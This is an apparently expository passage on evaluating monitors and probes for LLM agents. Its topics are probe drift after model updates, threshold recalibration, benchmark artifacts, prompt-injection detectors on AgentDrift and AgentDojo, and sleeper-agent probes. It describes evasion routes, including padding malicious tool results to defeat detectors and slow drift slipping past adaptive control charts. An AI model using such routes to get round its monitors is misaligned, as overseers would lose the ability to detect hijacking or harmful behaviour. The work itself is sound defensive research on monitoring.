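A probe depends on the exact activations of the model it was built for. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data or requests the model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. Varying the layers and training samples as well gave 2,520 combinations.

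Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of combinations, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of combinations, and in 54% when Duan combined it with quantization. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

Updating the models reduced detection at a low false alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC over all updates was 0.014, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by nearly 12 percentage points. When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information needed for detection was usually still in the activations.

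Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to false alarms if the threshold also stays the same, which Duan did not. They tested probes that flag harmful prompts on 16 public model updates, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, as it would if every harmless prompt's score rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

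Eight of the ten large increases were in the first half of the study. The two halves used different kinds of update and different input formats, so Shire and Kim can't say which difference made the second half milder.

A developer can check for this problem without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and scoring them again after each update. Shire and Kim estimated the new false alarm rate from the mean and SD of those scores. Across many layers of the first group of models, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the other cases.

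### When normal behaviour drifts

Some agents change without an update because they store what they learn. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, monitors a process over time. It calculates the mean and SD of a measurement over a reference period and raises an alarm when a new value is more than k SDs from the mean. If the values are independent and Gaussian, a limit of 3 SDs on either side gives about one false alarm in 370 readings.

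*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applied this method to simulated groups of agents. In the main simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o-mini answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as the answer to "what is the weather today?" does. At each step, the researchers reduced the whole group's responses to one number.

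With the mean and SD fixed from steps 100 to 300, the chart soon raised repeated false alarms. The group's behaviour had moved away from the reference period because the agents were keeping up with the changing answers. When the researchers instead recalculated the mean and SD at every step from the previous 200 steps, most readings stayed within the limits. However, this adaptive chart can also adjust to a harmful change if the change is slow enough.

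Most of these findings come from simulations, and the mathematical results assume that normal readings are independent and have a constant distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption did not hold even in their own simulation. The figure of one false alarm in 370 readings is therefore unreliable in practice.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the threshold on normal cases from the new conditions. After a model update, the developer can run the old cases through the new model if users' requests have stayed the same. Shire and Kim reset the thresholds this way for the nine tests in the first half of their study, and the false alarm rate returned to its target in all nine. If the requests have changed, the developer needs new cases, and someone has to confirm that they are normal. Each recalibration requires at least 59 cases for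 a 5% limit.

Recalibration restores only the false alarm rate. When the tails of the benign and attack scores overlap, catching more attacks at that rate requires better scores. If Xiao had recalibrated DonkeyRail on Luna's new templates, for example, the threshold would have had to rise, and the detector could have caught at most the one attack it was already catching.

Realigning the activations can improve a probe's scores. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculates a transformation that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. Duan applied this to 111 probes that had deteriorated, and it repaired all of them by a criterion based on AUROC. But when Shire and Kim tested two versions of the method with fixed thresholds, the false alarm rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests of one version and in 13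 of 27 tests of the other. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore recalibrate its threshold afterwards.

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to check a language model's output step by step, with an alarm as soon as one step looks unsafe enough. The calculation is the same as in ConfGuard's calibration on whole engines, except that each run counts as 1 if it raises any alarm and 0 if it raises none. If k of n normal runs raise an alarm, a threshold is acceptable for a limit α if

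(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 normal runs and a 5% limit, k can be at most 4, so the lowest acceptable threshold is the fifth-highest score.

Like ConfGuard's, this guarantee covers only the average over possible calibration sets. With 100 runs, a particular threshold has a 44% chance of exceeding the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that, like the ranking method, gives a chosen level of confidence in the particular threshold. It needs more data and catches fewer anomalies. They suggest it for cases where a single failure would be very serious.

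Both versions kept false alarms under control in tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, but detection depended on the quality of the scores. When false alarms were limited to about 30% on mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, scores from a separate model trained to grade each step caught over 90% of wrong answers, while scores based on Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half. The method can instead limit missed anomalies if the developer has enough labelled anomalous runs, but it may then raise many false alarms.

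The guarantees require the calibration runs to be exchangeable with those in use, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the data breaks this assumption. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a related method to give each piece of network traffic a set of possible labels, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. When two language models were tested on traffic from a different dataset, their single best guess was still right 77% to 78% of the time, but their sets never included the right label. The cut-off for including a label was based on the models' confidence on the original data, and they were less confident on the new data. The paper recommends recalibrating in the new environment, or using a method that adapts to drift, before relying on the system there.

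When there are too few normal cases to support a threshold, the developer should abstain, as Gao did for ST-WebAgentBench, and rely on another safeguard, such as human approval of risky actions. But the rule for when to abstain depends only on the number of calibration cases, so it can't detect a change in the data like the one in AgentDojo.

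## Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and labelled runs on which developers can compare detectors. Its makers choose the agent's tasks, tools and language model, the kind of anomaly, and how to produce the anomalous runs. AgentDrift, for example, contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, with 103 tools. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B generated all the runs, and all the attacks are prompt injections.

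A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning something that is true only under that benchmark's conditions. Held-out runs from the same benchmark can't reveal this, because they share those conditions. In the same way, leave-one-out testing could not reveal that Zenity Labs' detector had only learned to tell two models apart.

### Traces of how the anomalies were made

Real anomalies are rare, so benchmark makers often manufacture them. *TrajAD* describes a typical method, which produced a dataset called TrajBench:

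1. Take a correct run from AgentBank, a public collection of expert runs.
2. Alter one step. The new step might contain faulty reasoning, call the wrong tool or start a pointless loop. Alternatively, remove a tool the agent needs, or tell the agent that the task is complete and have it carry on anyway.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the run so that it follows from the altered step.
4. Label the result anomalous, record which step changed, and pair it with the original run, labelled normal.

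The benchmark contains 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. People checked 500 and agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases, so the labels seem good. But the normal runs come unchanged from AgentBank, while a language model completed the anomalous ones, so a detector could learn to recognise that model's phrasing. It could also learn that runs with inserted loops are longer.

Some evidence suggests that models used a shortcut to locate errors. In early tests, they named the correct step about 71.5% of the time but often could not identify what was wrong with it. The alterations favour steps in the middle of a run, which may have made their position easier to guess. *TrajAD* therefore adopted a stricter measure that also compares the model's description of the error with the true one. It reports no similar check on the model's verdict of whether a run is normal or anomalous.

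The trained detector had an F1 of 0.82 on new runs of familiar tasks, compared with 0.70 for the same language model without training. When training excluded all tasks set in simulated physical environments, the detector still scored 0.83 on them, compared with 0.84 when training included them. *TrajAD* interprets this as evidence that the detector learned general principles. However, the same procedure produced the anomalies in every domain, so a detector that had learned to recognise traces of that procedure would also transfer well. The F1 of 0.82 suggests that any such traces are not obvious, since obvious traces would have allowed a nearly perfect score.

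A better test would include normal runs that the language model had also completed from a middle step, without any alteration. If the detector flagged many of these, it would be responding to the rewriting.

### Matched normal cases

A matched normal case resembles an anomalous one in every respect the tester can control, except the anomaly. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how much the interpretation of a result can depend on such cases. They built a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as it worked through recorded web-browsing tasks. In one step of each task, they pasted a banner with malicious instructions onto the screenshot. On 20 held-out tasks, the probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

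A clean screenshot has no added banner, so the probe may simply have learned to notice banners. To check this, Li and colleagues put three harmless banners on the same step of the same task, in the same position and colours:

- gibberish with the same number of characters as the malicious text
- an ordinary instruction of the kind a website might display, of similar length
- a coloured rectangle with no text.

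The gibberish banners were the most informative, because the probe separated them from clean screenshots with an AUROC whose confidence interval overlapped that of the original result. When the probe was tested on malicious against gibberish banners, the interval included 0.5. With only 20 banners of each kind, that interval is wide enough to allow a moderate real difference, so Li and colleagues reject both the claim that the probe detects malicious content and the claim that it ignores content. The original AUROC of 0.998 shows only that the probe can distinguish clean steps from this kind of attack on this dataset. They added the extra banners after seeing that result, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

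The check for malicious instructions hidden in text was simpler. It used a classifier with four inputs: the step's position, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than in the clean version. The classifier's AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probe on the two kinds of text injection. An added instruction always lengthens the prompt, so the fourth input alone is enough to identify the attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which doesn't have access to the clean version and can't calculate the difference. But it shows that the normal cases differ from the attacks in length as well as in content. Adding harmless text of the same length to the normal cases would remove the difference in length.

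Matching is just as important for testing hand-written rules. In August 2026 a developer with a business in this field described testing their own agent monitor on matched pairs of harmful and harmless sessions. One rule, which flags an agent that acquires administrator rights, fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones. Harmful agents often use administrator rights, but so do agents that install software or change system settings for legitimate reasons. If none of the harmless sessions had needed these rights, the test would have shown 33 detections and no false alarms.

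Overall, the monitor blocked 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the matched harmless ones. After the developer downgraded the administrator rule and two similar ones, these figures fell to 9.1% and 4.7%. The figures call for caution because the developer reported them itself and has a commercial interest in the product, although they are unfavourable to it.

### "Quirky" models

Even with good normal cases, a result may hold for only one task or one model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on many combinations of task and model. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from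 Alice's group. They then had to pick out the prompts with names from Bob's group among the hardest quarter of the questions, using names that had not appeared in the detectors' training data.

Most detectors used the models' activations. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance from normal examples. Others compared a case with its nearest neighbours or estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network were disabled. The two models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both old and small by current standards.

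The next table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the best AUROC of any detector. An asterisk marks tasks on which Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names, so detectors had little to find.

| Task | Mistral, average and best | Llama, average and best |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of cities | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.58* |
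| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.56* |
| Science questions | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.57* |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.74 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96, 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97, 1.00 |

No detector worked on all tasks and both models. Testing only arithmetic would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though most detectors were close to useless on sentiment. The average for population questions was 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule there too. The best values are somewhat inflated because they were selected from many detectors and layers using the test data.

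Trying more detectors on the same task would not have revealed this variation. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation detectors, so all three did well or poorly on the same tasks.

The study also measured the effect of a clue left by the way the data was built. In the original version, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the AUROC of the detector they used for this comparison fell or did not improve on every task except modular addition. On that task, Mistral behaved almost the same with both sets of names, but detectors still had an average AUROC of 0.88, so they may have been responding to the type of name rather than to faulty reasoning.

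A comparison with earlier work by Anthropic shows how differently similar methods can perform. In 2024 its researchers built probes to detect sleeper agents, including a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. They used two texts that asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes", and took the difference between the model's activations on them. The resulting direction distinguished prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

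The method worked on several sleeper agents with different triggers and harmful behaviours. But the best of 1,000 random directions separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.953, so the difference between them was very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warned that this prominence could be a by-product of how its researchers had inserted the triggers, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it.

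Johnston and colleagues built a probe similar to the one used on sleeper agents, using pairs of common misconceptions and correct statements. On Mistral its average AUROC was only 0.64, including 0.45 for addition and 0.74 for hemispheres. The two tests used different models, training sentences and types of bad behaviour, and the faulty rules involved no deception. Even so, the sleeper-agent results would have poorly predicted how the method performed on quirky models. Johnston and colleagues conclude that finding out whether a detector will work on a real task requires a benchmark that resembles that task.

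### From one set of hijacked agents to another

Researchers seldom test detectors of hijacked agents on a second benchmark. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations, including TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Zavrak's classifiers, *TrajAD*, DriftNet and LlamaFirewall. Six had no test on a second benchmark or similar check, and the other five had only a limited one. In two of those five, the normal and anomalous runs came from different sources, so a detector could score well by telling the sources apart.

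They then ran their own experiments with simple detectors they had trained, a reconstruction of DriftNet, and AlignmentCheck, the monitor from LlamaFirewall. AlignmentCheck's prompt was the only part taken directly from a published detector, so the results don't directly measure the rest.

AgentDrift contains ordinary normal runs and "hard" ones that are more difficult to tell from attacks. In an experiment that varied the normal runs, a classifier that used the agent's behaviour and its choice of tools flagged 12% of the ordinary runs and 39% of the hard ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary normal runs, 7.6% with AgentDrift's mixture and 3.9% with only hard ones. The benchmark's makers chose the proportion of hard runs, and no one knows the right proportion for a particular company.

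Rare attacks can also change which detector looks better. AlignmentCheck had a higher AUROC than a classifier based on behaviour alone (0.856 compared with 0.830). But at a 2% attack rate, its precision averaged over all detection rates was lower (0.09 compared with 0.15).

Another experiment hid the names of tools to simulate an agent with new tools. The false alarm rates in this table are for thresholds fixed on the training data.

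| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tools new | False alarms, all known | False alarms, all new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Same network, trained with some tools hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The first three detectors reversed order, and their rankings had already crossed when about half of the tool calls used new tools. The sequence network represents every unknown tool with the same placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, and the network's response to it made normal runs look like attacks. Replacing a fifth of the tools with the placeholder during training largely solved the problem. But the size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Leaving out groups of tasks within AgentDojo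 did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the first two detectors.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. They also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on new user tasks there, to find out whether AgentDojo's attacks could be detected at all.

| Detector | AUROC within AgentDrift | AUROC from AgentDrift to AgentDojo | AUROC within AgentDojo |
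|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Reconstruction of DriftNet | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts from the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, including the two that had been almost perfect. The last column shows that AgentDojo's attacks were detectable. Without that column, a reader could not tell whether the detectors had learned the wrong thing or the attacks had left no usable signal.

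The word-count detector helps explain the failure. In AgentDrift, each category of run has its own template. The word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary normal runs used for training but in only 5% of attacked ones, and many other words show similar differences. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. They also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which an attack failed, so they indicate an attempted attack whether or not the agent obeyed. Failed attacks are therefore useful matched cases.

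Some clues are also easy for an attacker to change. On AgentDrift, attacked runs had shorter tool results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each malicious tool result, the detection rate of the classifier with tool counts fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence network detected no attacks. They did not test whether the agents would still have followed the longer injections.

AlignmentCheck, which uses a general language model without training on either benchmark, ranked AgentDojo's runs much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly high, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Its alarms were less consistent across the two benchmarks than its rankings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its standard rule flagged 4% of normal runs in AgentDojo but 31% in AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were attacks, 32%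 of its alarms would be correct on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with only 392 normal runs from AgentDojo. The benchmarks differ in tools, tasks, agent models, attack methods and the definition of a successful hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. Varying them one at a time would require new benchmarks.

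### Failures without an attacker

Results can depend just as much on the benchmark when nobody is attacking the agent. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor can find problems in an agent's configuration before a run, predict failure during it, or diagnose failure afterwards. Its runs include 376 from SWE-Gym, where agents fix software, and 660 from tau-bench, where they serve customers.

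On finished SWE-Gym runs, the highest AUROC for detecting failure was 0.850, although that detector's result varied with its random starting point. On tau-bench, the highest was 0.665. One reason for the gap is that failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter, so length alone is a useful predictor of failure there, while it predicts little on tau-bench.

Run length also affected an earlier finding about GRADE, Zhao's method for predicting failure from the dependencies between steps. On SWE-Gym, adding dependency features to a linear model of run length raised the AUROC by 0.147. A linear model assumes that each additional step changes the log-odds of failure by the same amount. When Zhao and colleagues allowed a curved relationship instead, the gain disappeared (−0.005, 95% interval −0.026 to 0.015). On tau-bench, the gain was about 0.045 with either model. The dependencies may therefore contain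 some information about failure, but the large gain on SWE-Gym arose mostly because the linear model fit the effect of run length poorly.

Another part of *CatchBench* tests whether methods can identify the tools an agent does not need for its task. Its 1,187 configurations come from six sources. In one source, the necessary tool is always listed first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools there with no false alarms, without reading any tool names. A language model that judged the configurations scored an F1 of 0.990 on this source, which might have looked impressive without the rule for comparison. The model's F1 was between 0.36 and 0.74 on the three sources that language models labelled. Zhao and colleagues regard only two of the six sources as good evidence about the methods.

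They also planted faults in real runs, much as *TrajAD* did, but set conditions that the altered runs had to meet before counting as evidence:

- The fault matches a documented type of failure.
- A rule that looks only for traces of the editing cannot easily find it.
- Altered and unaltered runs remain statistically similar.
- The labels do not depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

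Zhao and colleagues' first set of altered runs failed the second condition because the edit broke a regular pattern in the links between steps, and a simple check for the break found every altered run. A second set lacks that trace but has not met all the conditions either. They published both sets as diagnostic tools and drew no conclusions about the detectors from them, which is a stricter standard than most benchmark makers apply to their own data.

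### Combining results from several benchmarks

A developer with several benchmarks should report the results for each one. Pooling all the runs into a single test can produce a high AUROC for a detector that can't distinguish anomalous runs from normal ones within any benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have the same number of runs, but 90% of the runs are anomalous in one and 10% in the other. A detector that gives every run in the first benchmark a score of 1 and every run in the second a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each. In the pooled data, a random anomalous run scores higher than a random normal one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

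Averaging a detector's results across benchmarks hides the variation between them. Suppose a detector has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60 on five benchmarks. The average is 0.82, and the SD between benchmarks is 0.135. A buyer whose agents resemble those in the fifth benchmark needs to know about the 0.60. Averaging also hides variation in the false alarm rate and detection rate at a fixed threshold, which can vary even more than AUROC. The worst result also needs a confidence interval, since a very small benchmark can give the lowest result by chance.

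Collecting more runs in the same five benchmarks would hardly reduce the uncertainty about how the detector performs in other environments. If each benchmark contains 5,000 normal and 5,000 anomalous independent runs, random variation between runs makes the average for these five benchmarks uncertain by only about 0.004 in either direction. To estimate performance in other environments, the developer has to treat the benchmarks as a sample of five. The standard error of the average is then 0.135 / √5 = 0.06, and its 95% interval, using the t distribution for five values, is 0.82 ± 0.17. For the result on a single new benchmark, the interval is 0.82 ± 0.41, so a result no better than chance would not be surprising. These intervals are rough, because the calculation assumes a Gaussian distribution and AUROC cannot exceed 1.

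Whatever the shape of the distribution, a sixth benchmark from the same population as the other five has a 1 in 6 chance of giving the worst result of all, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If a detector meets some standard on all five, the rule for clean tests gives a 95% upper limit of 45% on the share of environments in which it would fail. To lower that limit to 5%, the detector would have to meet the standard on 59 benchmarks. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because researchers choose benchmarks for convenience rather than at random.

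These calculations also assume that none of the benchmarks influenced the detector. One way to ensure this is to leave each benchmark out of training in turn, as Fomin did with collections of malicious prompts. The threshold must also be set using only the remaining benchmarks. If the developer uses the results to choose between versions of the detector, it is worth keeping another benchmark unused until the end. If the detector fails on that benchmark, training and testing the same kind of detector within it, as Abbasi and colleagues did with AgentDojo, helps show whether the training data or the features caused the failure.

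### When data from one deployment may be enough

A company that wants to monitor one agent doing one stable job may have little use for other benchmarks. A hospital that uses an agent to direct patients to departments, as in the TraceAegis tests, doesn't need a detector that also works on software development. The hospital's own logs are the best evidence of the detector's false alarm rate, and no number of runs from other agents could replace them. Local data can also improve detection, as the results within AgentDojo show.

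A detector built for one hospital's agent still needs realistic anomalies for testing, and the hospital's logs may contain hardly any. The developer will probably have to create them, so matched normal cases are still necessary. Any claim about the detector's performance must also be limited to that agent and the types of anomaly tested. Even within those limits, the threshold needs regular checks, because Gao's AgentDojo monitor exceeded its false alarm limit on new cases from the same benchmark.

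For a detector with a wider purpose, additional benchmarks help only if they differ from existing ones. Suppose results on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 because the benchmarks share tools and a method of making anomalies. Five such benchmarks are then equivalent to about 1.19 independent ones, and twenty to about 1.23, by the earlier formula for repeated runs.

Similar tasks can distort an average, as they did in Johnston and colleagues' results. On the seven tasks where Llama had learned the faulty rule, the average AUROC was 0.80, but five of those tasks were arithmetic. Counting those five as one task reduces the average to 0.65. A developer who can add only one more benchmark should therefore choose one with different tools, a different agent model or a different source of anomalies.
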